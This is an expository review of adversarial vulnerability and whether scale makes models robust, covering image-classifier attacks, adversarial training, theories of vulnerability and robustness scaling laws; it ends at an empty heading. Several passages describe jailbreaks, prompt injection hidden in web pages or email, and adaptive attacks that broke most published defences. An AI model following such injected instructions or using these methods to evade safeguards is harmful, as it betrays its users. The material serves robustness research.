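# Adversarial vulnerability that persists as models grow stronger

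## What adversarial vulnerability is and how it is measured

An adversarial input is one that an opponent chooses to make an AI system fail where it would have succeeded on an ordinary input of the same kind. Researchers had been studying such inputs since at least 2004, in spam filters and similar software. The subject took its present form in December 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They took a random selection of pictures that AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, labelled correctly. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make AlexNet give a wrong label they had chosen. AlexNet labelled the altered pictures as ostriches, though to a person they look the same as the originals.

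A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published the best-known example, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, a newer classifier, correctly labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They moved every input value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, in whichever direction raised the network's error. The result still plainly looks like a panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Finding the directions takes one calculation, the same one that programmers use to train the network.

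Szegedy and colleagues had expected a network that recognises objects well to give the same answer before and after a tiny change to the pixels, since such a change cannot turn a car into a bird. They also found that a fair share of the altered images fooled networks other than the one they had attacked, including some trained on entirely different pictures.

### Average case and worst case

Researchers usually measure a classifier by its accuracy on a test set. This measure assumes that the test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training examples. Goodfellow (2018) recalled that machine learning reached human-level performance at many tasks around 2013 on tests of this kind. Before then, few researchers were interested in adversarial inputs, because models usually made mistakes on ordinary inputs too.

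Test accuracy is an average, so it can hide failures that an opponent could find. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Changes about a sixteenth as large, chosen to cause errors, brought accuracy to 0%. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails on only one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, and will probably report that it never does. An opponent searches for the failure instead of sampling at random, often using the system's own error as a guide.

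Robustness is how well a system performs on the worst inputs that an opponent can find within stated limits. It is much harder to measure than accuracy. A few hundred or a few thousand samples give a decent estimate of an average, but no sample of any size gives the worst case, and calculating it exactly is infeasible for most networks. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that such proofs covered only small changes to particular images and did not extend to other images. Nearly every robustness figure in the literature is therefore an upper bound that a better attack might lower.

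### What the attacker may do

The definition includes "within stated limits" because an attacker who may change a photograph without restriction can replace the panda with a real gibbon, and the new label is then no evidence of vulnerability. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, resources and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

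For images, the common limit is that the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. This describes real attackers poorly, since they have no reason to keep their changes invisible. Carlini and colleagues defend it as an exercise because a system that cannot withstand these small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, though a system that withstands them may still fail.

Other systems need other limits on the attacker. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program built to beat one particular opponent, against a victim, the Go program KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, it could run the victim's network on any position but could not read the numbers inside it. With a language model, the attacker may be the user, who writes a jailbreak, a prompt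 that makes the model do what it was safety-trained to refuse. The attacker may also be a stranger who uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or email that the model will read to divert it from its user's task. The stranger sees and controls much less than the user does.

Researchers follow a firm convention from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Defenders may rely on a secret that they can easily replace, such as a password or a fresh random number, but not on keeping the method secret.

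### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on ordinary inputs, and robust accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs that an attacker has altered. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported both for a network they had trained to resist attack. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Clean accuracy was 87.3%. Robust accuracy was 56.1% against an attack that takes a single step, 50.0% against one that takes seven smaller steps, and 45.8% against one that takes twenty. The network was the same in every test and only the attack changed, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is reported with it.

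The attack success rate is the share of cases the system fails under attack, counting only those it handled correctly beforehand. Mądry's network got 87.3% of cases right without an attack and 45.8% under the strongest attack, so that attack's success rate was 41.5/87.3, or about 48%.

Comparisons between models depend on counting only the cases that each model handled correctly before the attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how often models of different sizes refuse harmful requests. With no attack, the smallest model refused 55.6% of them and the largest 98.1%. If every harmful answer counted as a successful attack, the smallest model would have a 44% attack success rate without being attacked, and the largest would look far more robust merely because it was better at refusing. Counting only the requests that each model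 refused at first separates robustness from competence as far as possible.

The attack must also leave the correct answer unchanged. If an attacker rewrites a spam email into an honest one, it is no longer spam, so a filter that lets it through has made no mistake.

### Training against the attacker

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks made against it, so that it learns to withstand them. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single formula:

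$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\ \max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Here $x$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$, chosen from $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes the threat model allows. The model is $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers, and $L$ is the loss, a score that is high when the model's answer is wrong. The $\max$ means that the attacker chooses the allowed change that makes the loss highest. $\mathbb{E}_{x,y}$ averages that loss over inputs and labels from the data source, and the $\min$ means that the defender adjusts $\theta$ to make the average as low as possible. Without $\delta$ and the $\max$, the formula describes ordinary training.

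If the loss is small for every allowed change, the defender has a guarantee that no allowed attack works. In practice nobody can find the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the image back inside $\mathcal{S}$ whenever a step left it. They then updated $\theta$ on the altered image and moved on to the next. To check the search, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around a single image, and all the runs ended at similar losses. This is decent evidence that attacks of the same type won't do much better, but they conceded that it cannot rule out an isolated point with a higher loss that the search never reaches.

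Adversarial training with seven attack steps for every training step takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. It also reduces clean accuracy: the same architecture reached 87.3% with adversarial training and 95.2% with ordinary training.

An earlier version of the method needed less computation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on their own one-step attack and cut its error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with a large ε, the networks learned to handle that attack and had no robustness against multi-step attacks.

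### Why a defence must face adaptive attacks

A fixed attack was found earlier, usually against a different system. An adaptive attack is developed against the defended system itself. The two can give very different results. The CIFAR-10 network that scored 45.8% against attacks aimed at it scored 86.0% against attacks built on an undefended copy. A tester with only the second figure would conclude that attacks lower the network's accuracy by about one point.

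Some defences do well against old attacks without making the network much more robust. Many attacks use the gradient to work out which way to change each pixel. A defence can scramble or flatten the gradient, often without its designers intending it, so that these attacks fail even though the inputs that fool the network still exist. An attacker who understands this can build an attack on a similar network and use it against the defended one, or measure the error in some other way.

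Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Changes that large let an attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey square, and no classifier can tell identical squares apart. The reported accuracy was too high because the paper's attack was too weak to find those changes.

Defences have repeatedly failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with a particular defence in mind. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that, for images, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs in 2017, and a year later they and Anish Athalye broke seven of nine defences from a single leading conference. By 2020 most designers of defences were trying adaptive attacks themselves, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues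 (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen of those defences. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so each attack had to be fitted to its defence by hand. When the subject moved to language models, testers went back to lists of old prompts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, though most had originally reported rates near zero. As of May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* found no defence for deployed systems that satisfactorily combined scalability, proof and practical robustness.

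A fair objection to scoring defences this way is that it ignores how much an attack costs. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how expensive it would be to break. But a breakable defence can still be worth having, depending on how much it adds to the attacker's costs compared with the defender's.

### Which scale, and whose

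"More scale" can mean three things. The defender can train a larger or more capable model, with more parameters and more data, for reasons unrelated to attackers. The defender can also use more defence compute, which goes into finding attacks and training against them before release. The third option is more inference compute, the computation used to answer a single query. A Go program uses it to search more positions before each move, and a language model uses it to reason at greater length before answering. Inference compute is used on every query, including those that aren't attacks.

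The effects of network size and adversarial training interact. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. Adversarial training worked only when the network was large enough. This does not mean that a large network is robust without adversarial training.

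Attack compute is the computation used to find an input that works. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo with less than 14% of the compute used to train it. An attacker usually has to run the target model repeatedly, so each attempt against a larger model takes more compute, even if the model is no more resistant. A claim that larger models are "harder to attack" may therefore mean that more attempts fail, or only that each attempt takes more compute. For this reason, Howe and colleagues, whose models ranged from 7.6 million to more than 11 billion parameters, also expressed attack compute as a fraction of the compute used to train the target model.

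### Why people expected scale to be enough

The scaling hypothesis is the view that more compute, data and parameters, with known methods, will produce most or all of the abilities that AI still lacks. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after the release of the language model GPT-3, includes robustness among these abilities. Branwen writes that a network given more and harder tasks shows "ever more human-like performance, generalization, and robustness".

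Branwen argues that a network trained on little data relies on memorised fragments and superficial cues. With enough varied data, these shortcuts no longer suffice, because no set of them covers everything, and the network learns general rules instead. If adversarial inputs exploit leftover shortcuts, they should disappear as this happens, without any work aimed at removing them.

The track record made it easy to believe that scaling would make models robust. In his talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), one of the researchers behind the Go attack, observed that more compute and data had solved some problems that had resisted more than a decade of research. He also noted that researchers had written some 10,000 papers on adversarial examples without solving the problem. He worried that the first models capable of serious, large-scale harm might still be vulnerable to simple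 jailbreaks.

There was reason to doubt the hypothesis from the start. Carlini and colleagues had already described robustness as "orthogonal to performance", since an attacker could often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to the level of random guessing. The scaling laws that made the hypothesis credible are fitted curves that predict how a model's average loss on ordinary data falls with size, data and compute. They don't include the $\max$ over perturbations that defines adversarial loss, so a model can keep moving down such a curve while almost every input it handles correctly still has a near neighbour that it gets wrong.

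## Why an accurate model can remain vulnerable

Researchers have offered many explanations for why an accurate network can misclassify an input close to almost any input it gets right. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, March 2026) still found no consensus. Several explanations may be true at once, but they have different implications for scale. Scaling up should help if networks fail because they are too small or have seen too little data, but it won't be enough, and could make the problem worse, if they fail because ordinary training rewards the wrong thing.

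### Many small changes add up

The simplest explanation needs only a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "not a cat". An attacker who may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can add $\varepsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtract $\varepsilon$ from every input with a negative one. Every change then raises the score. With $n$ inputs and a mean absolute weight of $m$, the total increase is $\varepsilon m n$.

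A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs. Suppose that the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and that the attacker may move each value by 4 on a scale of 0 to 255:

$$\frac{4}{255}\times 0.01\times 150{,}528\approx 23.6$$

The average input contributes less than 0.0002 to the shift of 23.6. If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, that shift can raise the model's probability that the picture shows a cat from 0.01% to more than 99.9999%. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, the typical shift from noise is about 0.06.

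*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed this account and tested it on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the black-to-white range, in the direction set by the weights, raised the error to 99%.

In this argument, vulnerability grows with the number of inputs, $n$, and the number of parameters does not appear separately. Weights usually shrink as inputs are added, but even if they shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the total shift an attacker can cause grows as $\sqrt{n}$. Depth helps in one respect, because a deep network, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that stays flat around each training example and changes in between. However, ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function.

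Real networks are only roughly linear, so linearity can't fully explain their vulnerability. In an exactly linear model, a single step in the right direction is the best attack. Salvatore and colleagues object that attacks with many small steps work better in practice, as they did against Mądry's network.

### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that a vulnerable network has often learned patterns that do predict the correct label, whereas the linear account treats vulnerability as a side effect of arithmetic. The paper defines a feature as any number computed from the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and fragile (the paper's term is "non-robust") if an attacker's permitted changes can destroy or reverse that correlation. For example, ears help to identify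 a cat, but a faint pixel pattern that no person can see may help too, and ordinary training does not favor the ears.

In their main experiment, they picked a new label at random for each CIFAR-10 training photograph. They then altered each photograph slightly, until an ordinary network gave it the new label, and filed it under that label. To a person, most of the labels in the resulting collection look wrong, since a clear picture of a dog might be filed under "ship". They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. The alterations were the only useful link between picture and label in the training set, so they must have carried information that also applies to real ships.

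Because the alterations might have added a trace of visible ship, Ilyas and colleagues ran a harder version in which they chose the new labels by a fixed rule. Every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. A network that learned from the visible content would then misclassify dogs on the test. The new network still scored 43.7%, and 64.4% on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

In a reverse experiment, they built images that kept, as far as possible, only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy, so the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data. The same account explains why attacks carry over between networks. Attacks on one network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from that network's altered images.

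Researchers dispute how much of the problem fragile features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are fully useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks in one network's weights and use no feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases. Their experiment shows that fragile features exist and that networks can classify with them, but not that every attack uses them.

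This result is awkward for the scaling hypothesis, because Gwern Branwen argued that superficial cues stop working once the data are varied enough. Test scores show that fragile features do work on new data, so training on more data of the same kind will reinforce them, and a more capable network may find more of them. The evidence in 2018 supported this concern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes fooled the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, the change per pixel needed to fool a classifier shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The classifiers also differed in design, so the curve doesn't show that higher accuracy itself made them more vulnerable.

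### When accuracy and robustness conflict

If fragile features are useful, a model that gives them up should lose accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial two-class task in which this loss is unavoidable. One strong feature indicates the correct class 95% of the time, and no small change can flip it. Many weak features are each slightly correlated with the correct class. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker who changes each of them a little can make them all correlate with the wrong class instead.

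In this task, any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. On 5% of ordinary examples, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. A classifier with at most 1% error can fail on at most a fifth of these, so it must follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when the two kinds disagree. The attacker creates the same disagreement on the other 95% of examples, where the strong feature is right, by making the weak ones wrong. The classifier is then right on at most a fifth of that 95%, which is 19% of all examples. At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 76%.

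Unlimited data would not change these numbers, because they follow from the task itself, but changing the training objective can improve robustness. For a standard linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training produces over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces 95% on both.

Photographs may not resemble this task. People recognise objects accurately and small pixel changes don't fool them, which suggests that accuracy and robustness are compatible for many real tasks. Even when they are compatible, ordinary training can pick a fragile classifier, and Ilyas and colleagues give an example where it does so although a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly for handwritten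 digits, and lowered it when they were plentiful. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for two simple models that extra data can widen the gap in clean error between adversarially trained and ordinary models before it starts to narrow.

### Crowded space, inside the network and out

Two newer accounts are geometric. In the first, Salvatore and colleagues asked how much of the space of possible images a network confidently labels as, for example, "cat". They started from random noise, adjusted the pixels until the network was at least 90% sure, and repeated this many times. They then measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class vary in about 10 by the same measure. For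 an ImageNet network, the number was over 130,000 of 150,528. If the "cat" region spreads through nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog lies close to it.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, though even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions. CLIP learned from a massive collection of captioned images, but its regions were as large as those of ordinary classifiers, so broad training had evidently not shrunk them. They were just as large for a prompt of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

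It is less clear that the dimension explains the vulnerability. The search for each sample starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If the network is easy to fool, the search stops near where it started, and the samples will be almost as varied as noise. A high dimension may therefore be another measure of how easy the network is to fool.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, looked for a cause in the network's internal representations instead. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. ResNet-18, for example, distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 numbers. The directions that represent different concepts must then overlap, so strengthening one concept slightly changes others. An attacker can combine many of these small changes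 into a large one, much as in the linear example.

In small networks where Stevinson and colleagues could calculate the best attack from the overlaps, a standard attack method produced nearly the same attack, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is identical, and random changes score 0). As different networks arranged concepts more similarly, the share of attacks that carried over from one to another rose from 5% to 98%. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not its only cause. The theory makes no firm prediction about size, because a wider network has more room but may stay crowded if it uses that room to represent more concepts.

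### How much data robustness needs

So far there is little reason to expect a larger model, trained in the ordinary way, to become robust. Theories about the amount of data are kinder to scaling. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form round, overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. They set the overlap so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. To reach 1% error under attack, where the attacker may move each coordinate by ε, a simple averaging method needs a number of examples proportional to

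$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

once ε is large enough to matter. They also proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer examples than this by a factor of about $\log d$, every method is close to guessing under attack. For a fixed ε, a hundred times as many dimensions call for about ten times as many examples.

As the theory predicts, robustness on CIFAR-10 did not fully carry over to new pictures. An adversarially trained network withstood attacks on essentially all of its training pictures but only 47% of its test pictures, although it classified about 87% of the test pictures correctly when they were not attacked.

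The penalty depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every input is either +1 or −1, rounding each input to the nearer value removes the attacker's change, and one example is again enough. Images of handwritten digits are almost pure black and white, which helps explain why early defences did well on them but much worse on photographs.

Much of the extra data can also be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into wrong answers and answers that change when the input changes slightly. Checking for the second kind requires no labels, and adding unlabelled pictures improved robustness on both digits and CIFAR-10.

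Scale therefore helps when the extra examples are used to train for robustness. But nothing in the theory suggests that ordinary training on more data would discard a fragile feature that predicts well.

### How large a smooth model must be

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves the "universal law of robustness", the best-known argument that robustness requires a large model. The law concerns a function's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. If the constant is 5, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. A small constant therefore guarantees that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output.

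Take a model $f$ with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples, each with $d$ dimensions. Leaving aside logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits the noise, the law is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Quadrupling $p$ halves the bound, since $\sqrt{nd/4p}=\tfrac12\sqrt{nd/p}$. The standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. The bound is $\sqrt{784}=28$ with one parameter per image and 14 with 240,000 parameters. It falls to 1 only when $p$ reaches $nd$, about 47 million. Roughly $n$ parameters are enough to memorise the data, but memorising it smoothly takes $d$ times as many.

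The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, the labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit them with an error below the noise level, which requires memorising some of the noise. Without noise, a small and smooth rule might fit all the labels. Second, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which any smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Third, the model's output must depend smoothly on its parameters, which must not be astronomically large.

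The proof idea is to fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and then draw labels at random. Because of isoperimetry, the function can't be near +1 on a good share of the inputs and near −1 on another good share, so its chance of matching all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can produce roughly $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions. For any of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging this bound gives the law.

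Bubeck and Sellke also applied the formula to real data, in an exercise they called highly speculative. Because real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, they used a reduced "effective" dimension. They estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that people had trained robustly for ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion. On this view, robust ImageNet models might not have existed yet because nobody had built one large enough. Tests of larger, adversarially trained image classifiers provide more direct evidence about that guess than the theorem does.

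The theorem establishes that size is necessary for robustness, but does not establish that it is sufficient, because a lower bound that falls as $p$ grows allows a smoother fit without guaranteeing one. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, cites work by Simone Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. One becomes robust once it has about $nd$ parameters, as the law allows, while the other stays fragile however large it gets.

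Smoothness also doesn't guarantee robust accuracy. To show that about $nd$ parameters can be enough for a smooth fit, Bubeck and Sellke construct a function that has a gentle bump around each training example and is zero everywhere else. It fits the training data perfectly and has a small Lipschitz constant, but it would be useless on a new photograph.

The law also does not apply to a model if training stops before the model fits the noise. This makes it doubtful that the law applies to language models. Developers usually train these models on many more words than the models have parameters, so the models can memorise only a small part of the text. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026), however, describes them as large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly.

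Later work has tested how much the result depends on its assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, dropped isoperimetry and obtained a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. This bound lacks the factor $d$, so the need for $d$ times more parameters comes from the geometry of the data. In November 2026, Peter recovered the original rate under a weaker form of isoperimetry, and also for examples that depend on one another. Von Berg and colleagues proved a version for classifiers, in which a stable fit also needs about $nd$ parameters. Their proof uses the average distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different label. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, that distance grew as networks became wider and then levelled off.

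### A guarantee that grows with size

A result from July 2026 goes further and gives a guarantee that improves with size. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Their theorem covers a single-layer, linear simplification of attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. The attacker may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance $\rho$. The resulting extra loss is at most about

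$$C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}$$

where $d$ is the dimension of each example, $N$ the number of examples in the prompt, and $m$ the width of each attention head, one of the parallel units that do the combining. $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $\rho$, $m$ or $N$. For a given tolerable loss, the shift that the model can withstand grows at least as $\sqrt{m}$, so heads four times as wide tolerate twice the shift.

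Zhang and colleagues cite a lemma for the factor $\sqrt{d/m}$. The lemma bounds how sensitive the predictions are, but the bound doesn't contain $m$. The factor comes from an assumption about how sensitivity scales with head width. The theorem therefore shows what follows if wider heads are less sensitive, but gives less reason to believe that they are.

They also tested 21 pretrained language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, small by the standards of 2026. They flipped the labels on some of the examples in the prompt and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which a model still got 70% of answers right. In the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, with eight examples in the prompt, this share rose from 0.44 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, the 3-billion model tolerated a slightly larger share than the 7-billion one,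 0.60 compared with 0.57. In another family, a model with 590 million parameters tolerated more flipped labels than one with 1.3 billion.

These scores are hard to interpret as robustness. When 59% of the labels are flipped, most of the examples show the opposite rule, so a model that still answers correctly is probably relying on its training rather than the examples. The 70% threshold also mixes robustness with competence. Zhang and colleagues report that models with clean accuracy below 70% had almost no robustness, but those models miss the threshold even when no labels are flipped.

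## Image classifiers: how far scaling adversarial training goes

Researchers have tested the effect of scale on robustness most thoroughly on small photographs. Training on them takes fairly little compute, the attack is easy to define, and research groups have been trying to withstand the same attack since Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy against it in 2017. If adversarial training needed only more compute to succeed, it should have succeeded first on these images.

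### The standard test

The test uses the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, each 32 by 32 pixels, and allows a change of at most 8 to each colour value, the limit that Mądry and colleagues set. Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. Three follow the network's gradient. The fourth, which needs no gradient, tries random changes and keeps those that help. A network gets credit for a photograph only if it answers correctly under all four. The suite has no settings to tune, so a tester can't weaken it by choosing bad ones. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard, after trials on more than 50 models.

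RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their AutoAttack scores. An ordinary network on the list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Mądry's network scores 44.04%, a little below its original figure. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 score under 2%.

AutoAttack runs against the defended network itself, but it always uses the same four methods and can overestimate the robustness of a defence with unusual parts. RobustBench therefore also records the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For example, one network's accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 64.20% when testers added attack images made on the older network it was based on.

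The leaderboard also shows that larger networks and more data help. A 2021 training method that used a million extra synthetic pictures produced networks of four sizes. The smallest scored 56.66%, one with 36 million parameters 60.73%, one with 267 million 64.20%, and a still deeper one 64.58%. Howe and colleagues list several earlier papers that found that deeper networks, wider networks and more unlabelled data all improve the robustness of image classifiers.

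CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so millions more have to come from an image generator. The 267-million-parameter design scored 57.14% without extra pictures, 66.10% with 100 million synthetic ones, and 70.69% with only 50 million from a better generator. The training recipes also changed, so the pictures don't account for all of the improvement, but their quality evidently matters as well as their number.

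### A scaling law for robust accuracy

By 2024, the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100% and the best robust accuracy was 71%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether a lack of scale explained the gap. They trained eight networks of the same type, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once.

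They also varied the quality of the generated pictures, using seven generator settings. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. A perfect match scores 0, and their generators scored from 35.54 down to 1.65. They ran a ten-step attack on each picture before training on it. The whole project used more than $10^{22}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs).

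The law they fitted is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B'}{D^{0.23}}+E'$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training pictures, and $L$ a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked photographs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The third, $E'$, stays however much compute the defender spends. Better pictures lower $E'$, and they also make each increase in $D$ worth more. The two exponents are nearly equal, so a defender with a larger budget should increase the network and the data at about the same rate.

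The scaling law implied that the 267-million-parameter network was too big for its 50 million images, so Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same compute on a 79-million-parameter network and more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Their biggest run trained a 366-million-parameter network on 500 million images and reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, the latter a new record by almost three points.

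### What the next few points would cost

The published constants are enough to extrapolate the law by hand. For pictures with an FID of 1.65, $A$ is 6.69, $B'$ is about 7.53 and $E'$ about 0.561. Training takes about $7822\,N D$ FLOPs. With a budget of $10^{21}$ FLOPs, roughly that of the record run, the best split is about 200 million parameters and 640 million pictures:

$$L\approx\frac{6.69}{(2.0\times10^{8})^{0.24}}+\frac{7.53}{(6.4\times10^{8})^{0.23}}+0.561\approx 0.068+0.071+0.561=0.700$$

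In their experiments, robust accuracy was very nearly $1.2575-0.7496\,L$, which gives 73.3% here. Ten times as much compute, split optimally, reduces the first two terms by about 24% but doesn't change the third.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Pictures | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 0.2 billion | 0.64 billion | 73.3% |
| $10^{22}$ | 0.62 billion | 2.1 billion | 75.7% |
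| $10^{23}$ | 1.9 billion | 6.7 billion | 77.6% |
| $10^{24}$ | 5.9 billion | 22 billion | 79.1% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 83.7% |

The predictions are for a 40-step attack that takes less compute than AutoAttack and gives scores about one point higher. On this curve, the first extra point takes 2.4 times the compute, and the first five points take about 260 times. Reaching the last finite row, 79% accuracy at sorting thumbnails into ten classes, would take about 25 times the compute that Meta needed for its 7-billion-parameter Llama language model.

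A perfect generator, with an FID of 0, would raise the limit to about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited perfect data, matching human performance would take around $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024.

The plateau is less reliable than the slope. The equation includes a constant, $E'$, so its curve levels off somewhere whatever the data look like. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law without such a constant and a more elaborate curve with one. They present the three fits as broadly in agreement, but at $10^{25}$ FLOPs the plain power law gives a loss of 0.50, while the other two give 0.61 and 0.63. By their conversion, the power law's loss corresponds to 88% accuracy and the other two to about 80%. Their largest run used less than $2\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, too far from $10^{25}$ to settle which curve is right.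 Even if the plain power law is right, reaching 88% would take thousands of times the compute of the record run.

### More compute without more data

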